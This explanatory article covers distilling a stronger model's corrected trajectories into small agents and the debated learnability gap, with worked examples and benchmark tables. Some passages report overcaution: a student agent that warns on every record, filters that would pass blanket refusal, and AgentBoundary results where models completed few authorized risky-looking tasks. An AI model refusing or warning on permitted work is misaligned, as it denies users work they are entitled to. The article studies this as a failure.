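# What weak AI agents learn from a stronger model's corrected trajectories

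## What happens when a weak agent is trained on a stronger model's corrections?

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model together with its harness, the program that lets the model act. The harness shows the model a web page, file or database, carries out the command the model writes, and shows it the result. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Because agents buy, edit and delete things for their users, their errors do more harm than a wrong answer in a chat. For example, an agent can save false data or expose a customer's private details.

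A developer can make a cheap agent safer by training it on a stronger model's corrections. The developer collects the runs in which the small agent did something unsafe, has the stronger model rewrite them into safe ones, and trains the small agent to reproduce the rewritten runs. The motive is economic. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, note that the largest models are too slow and expensive to run in the background of daily work, while small open models do poorly without help. Many of the strongest models are also closed. Their owners sell the text but not the model's output probabilities, so a small model can learn only from written examples.

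### Teacher, student and trajectory

The teacher is the model that writes the training examples, and the student is the model that trains on them. The student is usually weaker, but the terms refer to roles rather than size. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent that learns from its own earlier runs as its own teacher.

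A trajectory is the record of one run. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a general instruction, a task description, and then a sequence of pairs (*a*₀, *o*₀), (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, where *a* is what the agent writes at a step and *o* is what the environment returns. What the agent writes usually includes a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the action. Long chains of thought include reflection, checking and retries. The web agents of Ishmam and Marino write five things at every step: free reasoning, a numbered plan, the number of the current plan item, a note to memory, and one browser command. Only the command reaches the browser, but the other four parts matter because the harness drops old pages to save space, and the agent then has only its own notes about them.

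Supervised fine-tuning turns trajectories into a changed student. At each point in the record the student assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the student so that the token in the example becomes more probable. In the notation of Slinko and colleagues, slightly compressed, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \log p_\theta\big(a_{i,t,j} \mid \tau_{i,<t},\, a_{i,t,<j}\big)$$

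The index *i* runs over trajectories, *t* over steps and *j* over the tokens in a step; θ is the student's parameters, and the terms after the bar are everything earlier in the record. A token the student already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The environment's replies appear in the history but add nothing to the sum, so the student learns what to write after seeing a page but isn't trained to predict the page itself.

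Two properties of this formula matter for safety. First, it weights every token equally, whether the token belongs to the decision or to the phrasing around it. When Ishmam and Marino measured a student's loss on unedited corrections from a strong teacher, the tokens of the corrected command accounted for only a few percent of the loss, and the reasoning accounted for most of the rest. Second, the formula has no term for why the teacher acted, so a student that predicts the right tokens from an accidental cue scores as well as one that predicts them from the fact that justified the action.

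### From a bad run to a training example

Ishmam and Marino first fine-tune the student on the teacher's own successful runs, because an untrained student fails almost every task. Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model, solved about 1% of their test tasks without training. They then let the student attempt the training tasks and keep the runs that failed.

A strong model reads each failed run to find the earliest step that led to the failure, and leaves the steps before it unchanged. It must locate this step carefully, because "correcting" a sound step would train the weak agent out of a good habit. *Open-OmniCoach* (2026), which deals with agents that answer questions about video, checks the important steps in order and stops at the first error or inconclusive judgement. It corrects the run from that step only if the error is confirmed.

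Methods differ most in how the stronger model rewrites the weak agent's trajectory. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), the teacher replaces only the wrong step, then the student carries on and the teacher intervenes again if it makes another mistake. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student begins, and the stronger model takes over at a randomly chosen step and continues to the end. Ishmam and Marino have the teacher rewrite every step from the mistake onward, each time looking at the page that the student saw. Developers must also decide whether the mistake should stay visible. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), the mistake stays visible and the teacher adds a first-person passage on what went wrong, why,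 and what to do instead. This gives the student an example of recovering from a mistake, which it would not get if the mistake were removed.

In a safety setting the rewrite can end in more than one acceptable way. *StepGuard* (2026) keeps a run fixed up to the risky step and regenerates the rest in one of two modes. The agent either declines with a one-sentence explanation, or explains the risk briefly and goes on with the job, minus the harmful part or with a safer tool. (One model writes both the unsafe runs and the safe ones there, under different instructions, so the contrast does not depend on a stronger teacher.)

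The corrected trajectories are then filtered. For ordinary tasks, success is a reasonable test, because if the student completes the job after the teacher intervenes, the intervention was probably right. Safety needs a separate test, because an agent can finish a job by unsafe means. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) runs a hazard detector after every action and marks the whole trajectory as unsafe if it detects a hazard at any step. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses a checking model to select the safe trajectories before fine-tuning. But a filter that checks only for safety would pass a run in which the agent refuses everything. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a version that ranks repairs only by security score, to test whether this leads to broad refusal.

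Slinko and colleagues offer some evidence from software repair that a filter can help even when it misses most harmful steps. They trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults. The student scored 7.0% before any training on the teacher's runs, 28.5% after training on all of them, and 30.9% after training on the successful ones alone. It scored highest, 32.2%, when the researchers kept the failed runs but left out of the loss the steps that a critic model had marked as harmful to the task. In 20 runs that the researchers labelled by hand, the critic had caught only 28% of the harmful steps. This is less reassuring for safety, because each unsafe step that the filter misses trains the student to behave that way, and the experiment did not measure unsafe actions.

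### An invalid address

Suppose a user asks an agent working in a company's customer records to create an account for Harbour Foods with the email address orders@harbourfoods.test. The form accepts the address because it is formatted correctly, but addresses ending in ".test" do not belong to real mailboxes. The company wants the agent to warn the user before entering such an address.

| Step | Original run | Corrected run |
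|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the form for a new account | Same |
| 2 | Enters the name | Same |
| 3 | Enters the email address | Reasons that the address cannot be genuine; sends the user the message "This email address does not look real. Should I continue?" |
| 4 | Clicks Save | Waits for the answer |

The rule and the kind of software come from *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026), which reports real experiments of this sort. Only the teacher had the safety rules in its instructions, so the student had to work them out from examples.

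The corrected run contains both a surface form and a trigger, which are easy to confuse. The surface form is the wording of the warning, the command that sends it, and its place between the name and the email. The trigger is the invalid address, which makes a warning the right action. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the warning given the whole history, which also includes a new-account form, a company name just entered and an empty email field. If all the examples share these features, the student can learn to give the warning in response to any of them without increasing its loss.

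The student may warn only when it should, always warn, or warn only in situations that resemble the examples, such as a new account with an address ending in ".test".

| Situation | Student that warns when it should | Student that always warns | Student that warns only near the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account, address ending in ".test" | Warns | Warns | Warns |
| New account, genuine address | Saves | Warns | Saves |
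| Existing contact, new address ending in ".localhost" | Warns | Warns | Saves |

All three students would get full marks on a test made of situations like the first row. The student that always warns also looks safe in the third row, and its fault shows only when the address is genuine. This fault is similar to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but milder. It still does harm, because people who get a warning with every record stop reading warnings. The training data affects which student emerges. If no example shows the same form with a good address, always warning fits the data as well as the correct rule does. *StepGuard* adds separate runs with the same tools and no risk for this kind of reason, and *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on benign examples.

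Released models can be cautious without reliably recognizing when caution is needed. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on matched versions of the same task, some of which look risky but are fully authorized while others look routine but are not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorized actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorized tasks. A low completion rate could reflect lack of skill, but that seems less likely for Qwen3.8-27B, which completed 37.1% of the authorized tasks while an "uncensored" version of it completed 90.2%. The uncensored version also blocked far fewer of the unauthorized actions (66.4% against 97.4%). The experiment did not examine training on corrected trajectories, so its results illustrate the failure but don't measure how often this training causes it.

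Yang and colleagues point out that the facts that determine whether an action is permissible may appear only during the run, a complication chat models seldom face. If the user had asked the agent to copy the email address from an old record, nothing in the request would be wrong, and the agent would encounter the trigger several steps later, on a page it had opened itself.

### The student's own states

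The teacher might also never have seen that page. A student's own states are the situations it reaches by its own actions, as opposed to those recorded in the teacher's examples. In the corrected run above, the decision to warn comes while the email field is empty. A student might fill in the email first, or return to the form after a wrong click and find the address already there. The trigger is present and the right action is still to warn, but no corrected trajectory contains the history leading up to that point.

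Even a low error rate makes this common. Suppose a student errs on 2% of steps while it is in familiar states. Over a 30-step task, it has a 45% chance of making at least one error. If it never recovers from the first error, it spends an average of nearly 8 steps in error. If it always recovers immediately, it averages 0.6 errors. In the worst case, then, the number of steps in error grows with the square of the task's length, while with recovery it grows only in proportion to the length. Ishmam and Marino trace this analysis to a 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues, whose remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner visits.

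Corrected trajectories go part of the way towards that remedy. They begin with the student's own run, so the first mistake occurs in a state the student reached itself. If the teacher then takes over the run, every later page results from the teacher's actions. A teacher that instead edits each step against the page the student saw also has to decide what to do at step 4 of the Harbour Foods run, with the bad address already in the form and the Save button next, which is a decision a takeover run would never include.

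The way a teacher corrects a student can make a large difference. Ishmam and Marino compared two methods on TimeWarp, a benchmark of web tasks, using the same 4-billion-parameter student and training objective. The student succeeded on 17.5% of tasks when trained on trajectories the teacher had taken over, and on 33.0% when trained on step-by-step edits in the teacher's own style. Their best variant, which used edits in the student's style, reached 41.1%, still well below the teacher's 70.9%. The comparison covers only one student and measures task completion, not safety. It also doesn't permanently settle which method is better, because the student changes with training and will reach new states.

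Whether corrections make a weak agent safer therefore depends on two things. The first is whether the student can learn the trace at all. Small models sometimes end up worse after training on a stronger teacher's traces, or on longer traces, than after training on simpler ones. This finding, called the learnability gap, is disputed. The second is whether a student that reproduces the warning has also learned what should trigger it. If it has, it will warn about a false address on a form it has never seen and save a genuine one without comment.

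## Do small models learn less from stronger teachers?

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, gave the learnability gap its name. In their experiments, students with up to about 3 billion parameters scored higher in mathematics after training on short solutions than on long ones, and the very smallest also scored higher after training on a small teacher's solutions than on a large teacher's. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, went back to the same data and found that most of the students had been better at mathematics before any of this training. They don't deny that the gap exists, but they doubt that it should often decide which teacher a developer picks. (They use the older name, capacity gap, which comes from research on students that learn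 from a teacher's output probabilities.)

### Ten students and two comparisons

Li and colleagues started from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset that covers seven areas of mathematics. Their ten students were all open models, six from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (0.5B to 32B) and four from the Llama family with 1B to 70B. All ten were "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions.

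One comparison varied the length of the traces by having two teachers of equal size solve the problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long chains of thought, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. For example, to find the sum of the odd divisors of 60, the short solution factorizes 60 into 2² × 3 × 5, drops the twos, and adds 1 + 3 + 5 + 15 to get 24. The long solution is also correct, but it lists all twelve divisors with the prime powers that make up each, picks out the odd ones, adds them, and then confirms the answer by the shorter method.

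The other comparison was between a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their solutions differ more in how much they spell out than in length. To find a common divisor of 128, 144 and 480, the large teacher writes 128 as 2⁷ directly, while the small teacher divides by two seven times, one line at a time.

In each comparison the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, which left 5,383 problems for the length comparison and 4,539 for the size comparison. Each student trained on one set of solutions for two passes and then took five tests: GSM8K (1,319 elementary problems), the MATH test set (5,000), OlympiadBench (675), AMC 2023 (40) and AIME 2024 (30). The last three draw on mathematics competitions. A student's score *P* is the plain average of its five percentages, and the two gaps are

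$$\Delta_{\text{long}} = P_{\text{long}} - P_{\text{short}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{large}} = P_{\text{large}} - P_{\text{small}}$$

Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 7.1 points lower after training on long traces than on short ones, and the 3B model scored 3.1 points lower. The 7B model scored 1.7 points higher with long traces, and the 32B model 13.7 points higher. The Llama models followed the same pattern, with long traces becoming the better choice between 3B and 8B. The pattern was weaker for teacher size. Only the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models and the 1B Llama model did better with the small teacher, by 0.8 to 3.5 points.

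### How much a few problems can move the result

The average gives AIME's 30 problems the same weight as MATH's 5,000. One AIME problem changes the average by about 0.7 points, and one AMC problem changes it by 0.5. The researchers trained each student once and collected one answer per problem, so luck isn't averaged out. Two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points that the 3B student lost with long traces. Eighteen AIME and AMC problems account for 10.5 points of the 32B student's 13.7-point gain.

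As a check, the table shows the result without those two benchmarks, using the scores that Li and colleagues published for each benchmark.

| Student | Long minus short, all five tests | Long minus short, without AIME and AMC | Large minus small teacher, all five tests | Large minus small teacher, without AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −5.4 | −3.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −8.6 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
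| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | −2.9 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +0.6 | +6.6 | +7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +2.1 | +3.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +5.4 | +6.5 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −4.5 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | −1.9 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +4.6 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +1.1 | +4.3 | +1.3 |

The result for long traces holds up well on the average of the three remaining tests. None of the ten rows changes sign, and the losses of the three smallest students are several times larger than the sampling error of about one point, but the benefit to the largest students shrinks.

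The result for large teachers is harder to judge, and any effect is small. Without the two small tests, all five students of up to 3B do better with the small teacher, so the noise had partly hidden the pattern. But the differences are only 1.0 to 1.7 points, not much more than sampling error. The researchers also tried two other pairs of teachers, from the Gemma and Llama families. The smaller teacher did better in seven of those ten combinations of small student and teacher pair, but by less than a point in six of the seven.

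### What a small student already knows

Even in the original experiments, students of the same size could respond quite differently to the same traces, depending on their earlier training. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model of the same size specialized in mathematics. The specialized model lost much less from long traces and gained more from the large teacher. They conjecture that small students struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. They also found a larger gap in base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, than in Instruct models of the same size.

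The researchers then looked at what the traces had changed. For each token in text that a 3B student wrote after training, they calculated how highly the same student would have ranked it before training. The tokens that had risen most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". In one example, the student has to find the largest *y* for which *x*² + *y*² = 14*x* + 48*y*. It completes the squares, identifies the equation as a circle, and gets the answer, 49. Then it writes "But" or "wait" and repeats the same reasoning several more times without finding anything new.

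This doesn't prove that the student learned only style, because the measurement shows how its token rankings changed, which is not quite the same as what it learned. A token can only rise in rank if the student ranked it low before, and an Instruct model probably ranked the right number or symbol high already.

### Mixing long and short traces

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy called Mix Distillation. (Distillation means training a student on a teacher's output.) One version mixes long and short traces, and the other mixes traces from the large and the small teacher. In both, one example in five is the harder kind, meaning a long trace in the first version and a large-teacher trace in the second. The researchers hoped that a mostly familiar training set would let the student learn some of the difficult material without moving too far from its own way of writing.

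Qwen2.5-3B did better with mixed training data than with either type alone. It averaged 45.9 with a mixture of long and short traces, against 40.3 with only long traces and 43.4 with only short ones. With traces from both a large and a small teacher, it averaged 45.8, against 39.7 with the large teacher alone and 39.4 with the small one alone. Llama-3.2-3B also improved, but by less, averaging 35.1 with mixed lengths, against 32.5 with long traces and 33.1 with short ones.

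The Qwen student's answers averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces, 576 after short ones and 1,249 after the mixture. In the paper's example, the student trained on long traces repeats itself and never stops, and the one trained on short traces gets the answer wrong. The one trained on the mixture tries an alternative, then finishes with the correct answer.

The mixture is best compared with short traces alone, because a developer could simply have used those. It beats them by an average of 2.5 points across the five benchmarks, but 1.5 of those points come from three AMC problems. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, the mixture leads by 3.7 points, a gap unlikely to be due to the choice of test problems. On GSM8K it is slightly behind. The researchers also chose the best proportion, one in five, by comparing averages on the same five benchmarks. Using the same test to choose a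 setting and to measure it tends to inflate the result, though probably not by much when there are so few settings.

### Better before training

Li and colleagues compared students only after training. Kajitsuka and colleagues also measured the pre-distillation baseline, the student's score before it trains on any teacher traces. They retrained the six Qwen students using the published traces, code and training settings, then tested the trained and untrained versions with the same prompt. In most cases the trained student scored below its baseline.

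If both kinds of trace make a student worse, a gap of −7.1 means that long traces do more harm than short ones, not that the student learns more from short ones. A developer who read only this comparison would pick the short traces, when it would have been better not to train the student on either.

Kajitsuka and colleagues do not identify the cause. Recent Instruct models have already been trained heavily on mathematics, so a few thousand more solutions may teach them little and disrupt what they can do. The students could also be forgetting what they learned earlier, or the new solutions could be worse than those the developers used.

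Another experiment, which included pre-distillation baselines from the start, suggests that the number of examples matters a lot. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, in sets of 8,000 to 220,000 examples. They sampled four or eight answers to each test problem, so their scores depend less on luck.

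With 8,000 examples, students of every family lost accuracy. Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its baseline, and even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%. Accuracy rose again with more examples, and the larger students recovered sooner. The 14B model was well above its baseline after 16,000 examples, and the 1.5B model was slightly above its own after 32,000. The smallest students were still below their baselines after all 220,000 examples, with Qwen2.5-0.5B at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B at 15%, down from 24%.

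Luo and colleagues had no short traces for comparison, so their experiment doesn't show whether short ones would have been better. In the original study, Li and colleagues trained on 5,383 long solutions, fewer than Luo and colleagues' smallest set. If Li's students followed the same curve, the 1.5B student's large deficit was measured early on it, and some of that deficit might have disappeared with six times as much data. More data would probably not have been enough for a 0.5B student.

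### The filter and the number of updates

Kajitsuka and colleagues object to two more features of the original design. One is the rule that a problem counts only if both teachers solved it. The rule makes sense for a researcher who wants to compare two ways of explaining the same solution. For a developer it removes much of the reason to hire the stronger teacher, which solves more problems and solves harder ones. They also set aside the cases in which the student is larger than its teacher, since the purpose of distillation is usually to get a cheaper model. That applies to half of the students in the comparison between the 72B and 3B teachers. (A sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, was the same model as its small teacher, so it trained on its own correct answers.)

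Their most specific criticism concerns Mix Distillation. During training, a model processes a batch of examples and then updates its parameters. In the published code, the ordinary runs used batches of 2 and updated after each one. The mixed runs used batches of 5 and updated after every fourth, so each update drew on 20 examples. The larger batches probably come from the mixing ratio, because a batch of five can hold one difficult example and four easy ones. With *N* examples and two passes through the data, the number of updates is

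$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{2N}{2 \times 1} = N, \qquad \text{mixed: } \frac{2N}{5 \times 4} = \frac{N}{10}$$

With 4,539 examples, an ordinary run makes about 4,540 updates and a mixed run about 454. Spreading the work over several processors divides both numbers by the same factor. Both kinds of run used the same learning rate, so the mixed runs had far less opportunity to change the student. If training makes students worse, a method that trains them less will look better whatever data it uses.

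To test this, Kajitsuka and colleagues gave ordinary runs the same effective batch size as mixed ones and compared the students on 500 MATH problems. Mixing no longer helped, as students trained only on the large teacher's solutions did at least as well as those trained on the mixture. Across the methods, making fewer updates was associated with less damage.

The test shows that the difference in updates was big enough to produce an apparent benefit, but it doesn't settle the original claim, because the student was Qwen2.5-7B and the original results were for 3B models. The learnability gap reverses at 7B. Li and colleagues themselves found that a 7B student did 6.6 points better with the large teacher than with the small one, so it had little to gain from a mixture that takes four in five examples from the small teacher. The retest also covered only the mixture of teachers, not the mixture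 of long and short traces. Finding out how much of the 45.9 came from mixing would require repeating the test with the 3B student and both mixtures.

### A test where training helps

Kajitsuka and colleagues then searched BIG-Bench Hard for tasks on which small models have something to gain. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning puzzles, such as putting words in alphabetical order, supplying missing closing brackets, or working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. They kept the 15 tasks on which the teachers, on average, beat the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points, a larger gap than on the mathematics benchmarks.

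Each task had about 150 training examples and about 100 test examples. The students were Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B. One pair of teachers differed in size (14B and 72B), and the other in the length of their reasoning (Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview, as before). Each student trained on every example its teacher had solved, even if the other teacher had not solved it.

The table gives averages over the 15 tasks, calculated from the scores in the paper. The scores before training are a rough guide because they come from all the examples, not just the test examples.

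| Student | Before training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short-trace teacher | Long-trace teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Here the training clearly works. The smallest student roughly doubles its score, whichever teacher it has.

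Kajitsuka and colleagues said a task showed a capacity gap if the weaker teacher gave better results for the smallest students but lost its lead as the students grew. They counted only tasks on which training reliably helped. The pattern appeared in 8 of 11 such tasks when they compared teachers of different sizes, and in 2 of 10 when they compared long and short traces.

They conclude that the gap doesn't consistently dominate. In the comparison of teacher sizes, though, the 0.5B student does better with the 14B teacher than with the 72B one on eight of eleven tasks, and by 4.4 points on average. Every larger student does better on average with the 72B teacher. On one object-swapping task, the 0.5B student scored 95% after the 14B teacher and 69% after the 72B teacher, which is a lot to attribute to chance. But results vary widely across tasks, and if the two teachers were equally good for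 the 0.5B student, the 14B teacher would still lead on eight or more of the eleven tasks about one time in nine.

The repeat runs don't resolve this. Kajitsuka and colleagues retrained students on four tasks with three random seeds and found no gap larger than the variation between runs. But they chose tasks where they had seen no gap or where training had helped little, and they repeated none of the eight tasks where the pattern had appeared.

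The result for long traces differs more clearly from the mathematics experiments, because the long-trace teacher has a small lead at every student size, including 0.5B. One reason may be that the "long" traces were not very long. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the smallest student's answers averaged 449 tokens after training on long traces and 299 after training on short ones. In the mathematics experiment, the 3B student's answers were almost six times longer after training on long traces. The puzzle results may therefore be weak evidence about how well a small model learns from traces with thousands of tokens of reflection.

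### When the stronger teacher wins

When one teacher was much better than the other at the task, its students usually did better too. The bracket puzzle shows this most clearly. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 72B teacher solved 61% of these puzzles and the 14B teacher solved 32%. Over three runs, a 1.5B student averaged 49.7% when taught by the 72B teacher and 13.0% when taught by the 14B teacher, with a spread of about two points in each case.

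Most of that advantage came from the number of correct examples. The stronger teacher had solved 90 of the training puzzles and the weaker one 49. When Kajitsuka and colleagues cut both sets to the 44 puzzles both teachers had solved, the average difference between the two teachers' students fell from 18.5 points to 3.3. The difference also shrank in the word-sorting task, where the stronger teachers had supplied about a third more examples than the weaker ones.

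Across all 15 tasks, students of the 72B teacher averaged half a point more than students of the 14B teacher without this filter, and 1.4 points less with it. The rule in the original experiment could therefore turn a small advantage for the stronger teacher into a disadvantage. For the 0.5B student, however, the 14B teacher's lead stays at a little over 4 points even when both teachers contribute the same number of examples. This is some evidence that the larger model's solutions are harder for the smallest student to learn from, not just fewer in number.

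Even that isn't always true of 0.5B models. On a task with several steps of arithmetic, the same student went from 27% before training to 58% with the 14B teacher and 89% with the 72B teacher. The two teachers were about equally accurate on this task, so the difference can't come from the amount of data. This was one of three extra tasks with less room for improvement, and results on them were erratic. On another, counting objects, a 7B student fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher.

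In a broader study, again on mathematics, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) paired 11 reasoning teachers with 5 base-model students and trained each of the 55 pairs three times. Their paper, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, reports that across the five students, a teacher's size had almost no correlation with how well its students did (0.01 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking), and its own test score had only a weak one (0.23). The best teacher for a 3B student was an 8B model, which brought the student to 34.2%, while DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, brought it to 29.6%. A 4B teacher brought a 14B student to 76.8%, within a point of the best result. All the teachers were strong reasoners that wrote long traces, so the study doesn't compare long traces with short ones. Yang and colleagues also propose a measure of how well a trace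 suits a particular student.

### A conditional effect

The learnability gap is real in some circumstances, but the student's size alone doesn't predict it. The evidence is strongest for students of 1.5B parameters or fewer that train on a few thousand very long solutions in a subject where they have little left to gain from them. Two research groups have independently found large losses in this case. The gap between large and small teachers is less certain, and a developer can often make up for it by choosing a teacher that solves many more of the problems.

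Researchers still treat the gap as an accepted finding. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) lists it among the results that later work builds on. It also describes newer experiments with teachers whose style can be adjusted gradually from long reasoning to none. Their students typically do best when the teacher's style is between the two extremes.

None of these studies trained an agent or counted unsafe actions. Their students answered single questions, and a program could check the answers. Experiments on agents that work in a computer's terminal come closer to the case of corrected trajectories. Even so, how well a model performs before distillation matters as much for safety training as for mathematics. The untrained web agent of Ishmam and Marino had almost everything still to learn, like the students on the bracket puzzle. Safe behaviour may be different, because a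 small Instruct model may already question a suspicious email address some of the time. A few thousand corrected trajectories could weaken that habit, just as a few thousand correct solutions weakened the students' mathematics. To find out, a developer would have to measure unsafe actions and completed tasks before training starts.

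## What makes a correct trace hard for a small model to learn?

The students in these experiments trained on solutions with correct answers, so wrong answers in the training data can't explain why some students got worse. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, but these overlap, and an experiment that supports one often fits another. It therefore helps to ask what result would count against each.

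### Improbable tokens

Because unlikely tokens add the most to the loss, a handful of them can outweigh the rest of a trace. Take an invented trace of 100 tokens. The student gives 93 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other seven a probability of 0.005. The loss is

$$93 \times (-\ln 0.9) + 7 \times (-\ln 0.005) \approx 9.8 + 37.1 = 46.9$$

The seven improbable tokens account for 79% of the loss. The imbalance is smaller in real traces. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a tutor adds hints to another model's reasoning. The hints are only 3.5 to 4.6% of the training tokens, but they account for a fifth to a quarter of the loss when training starts.

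These tokens affect training somewhat less than their share of the loss suggests. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the slope with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. The slope is 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.995 for a token at 0.005, so the seven tokens account for about 43% of the total. That is still a large share for 7% of the text, but the slope is hardly any larger for a token at 0.001 than for one at 0.1.

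Some of this effort goes into learning the teacher's mannerisms. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that many of the tokens in a teacher's trace to which a student model assigns low probability are self-talk, such as "hmm" and "wait". *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) lists interchangeable openers such as "Okay" and "Alright" among the most frequent low-probability tokens.

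Other improbable tokens are part of the correction itself. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) shows three examples in which a trace keeps its opening and then branches off into a corrected solution, as corrected trajectories do. In the first eight sentences after the branch, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student gave the typical token a probability three to five times lower than in the later text. Those sentences contained substantive steps, such as defining the variables for a word problem.

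### Letting the student veto the teacher's tokens

Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, tested the idea by having teacher and student write each trace together. The teacher proposes the next token, which goes into the trace if the student gives it a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise the student writes its own token, and the teacher continues from there. The two models attempt each problem up to 16 times, and only solutions with correct answers are kept. The researchers first called the method Reverse Speculative Decoding. It is called Interleaved-Policy Distillation in what appears to be a later abstract of the same paper, reproduced on DAIR.AI's summary page *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*.

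The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the teacher was a 7B reasoning model. For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Training data | Tokens below 1% | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 6.70% | 20.64 |
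| Jointly written solutions | 0.09% | 27.21 |

The drop of 5.3 points is much larger than the gain of 1.3, and the improbable tokens may not account for all of it. The mathematics tests cut answers off at 8,000 tokens, which penalizes a student that has learned to write at length. The jointly written set also contained far less text. Only 180 of its 1,000 examples were complete solutions, and the rest were 128-token openings, so training on it probably changed the student less.

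In a control experiment, Kim and colleagues had the student write solutions alone, with 203 attempts per problem to match the pair's compute. The student solved 189 problems, slightly more than the pair had, and its solutions contained almost no improbable tokens. Training on them still left the student below its original score. This makes it less likely that a small, familiar dataset was enough, and suggests that the teacher's contribution matters, provided that the student can follow it.

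The later abstract reports a larger gain, from 24.55 to 29.72 averaged over seven benchmarks. It also reports that two simpler remedies, discarding unsuitable traces and leaving tokens out of the loss, did not work as well. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that improbable tokens do harm only through the loss, because leaving them out of it should then have been enough. Those tokens would still be in the history, so the student would still be training to continue from a turn it would hardly ever have taken.

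Related methods also suggest that it helps to have the student and teacher write the training text together. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the opposite arrangement in *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, where the student proposes tokens and the teacher approves them. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026), a different method with the same initials, adjusts how much each model contributes. In that study, mixed text worked better than text from either model alone, and weak students gained substantially.

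### When the improbable token is the lesson

A token can also be improbable because the student is wrong. In an example from *TIP* (2026), a student gives 99.8% probability to repeating the variable *k* from the problem, while the teacher's first choice, at 49.9%, is to try the number 2. The paper counts this as one of the strongest corrective signals in the batch. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) trains on only two tokens per trajectory, chosen for extreme disagreement between teacher and student. It finds these tokens particularly effective, but argues that a student at least as large as its teacher can match the teacher's preferences better than a small one can. Both methods need the teacher's probabilities, which rules out most closed models as teachers.

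This is a serious problem for safety corrections. In the Harbour Foods example, the agent typed in an invalid address without asking. If it does so nearly every time, it probably gives the first token of a warning less than a 1% chance. The 1% rule would then replace that token with the student's own choice, which is to type the address. A safety filter would discard the run, leaving mostly examples where the student was already likely to warn. A developer could apply the rule to the reasoning and exempt the command, but Kim and colleagues worked with mathematics and science questions, where this problem is less serious because many solutions reach the same answer.

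### Novelty and familiarity

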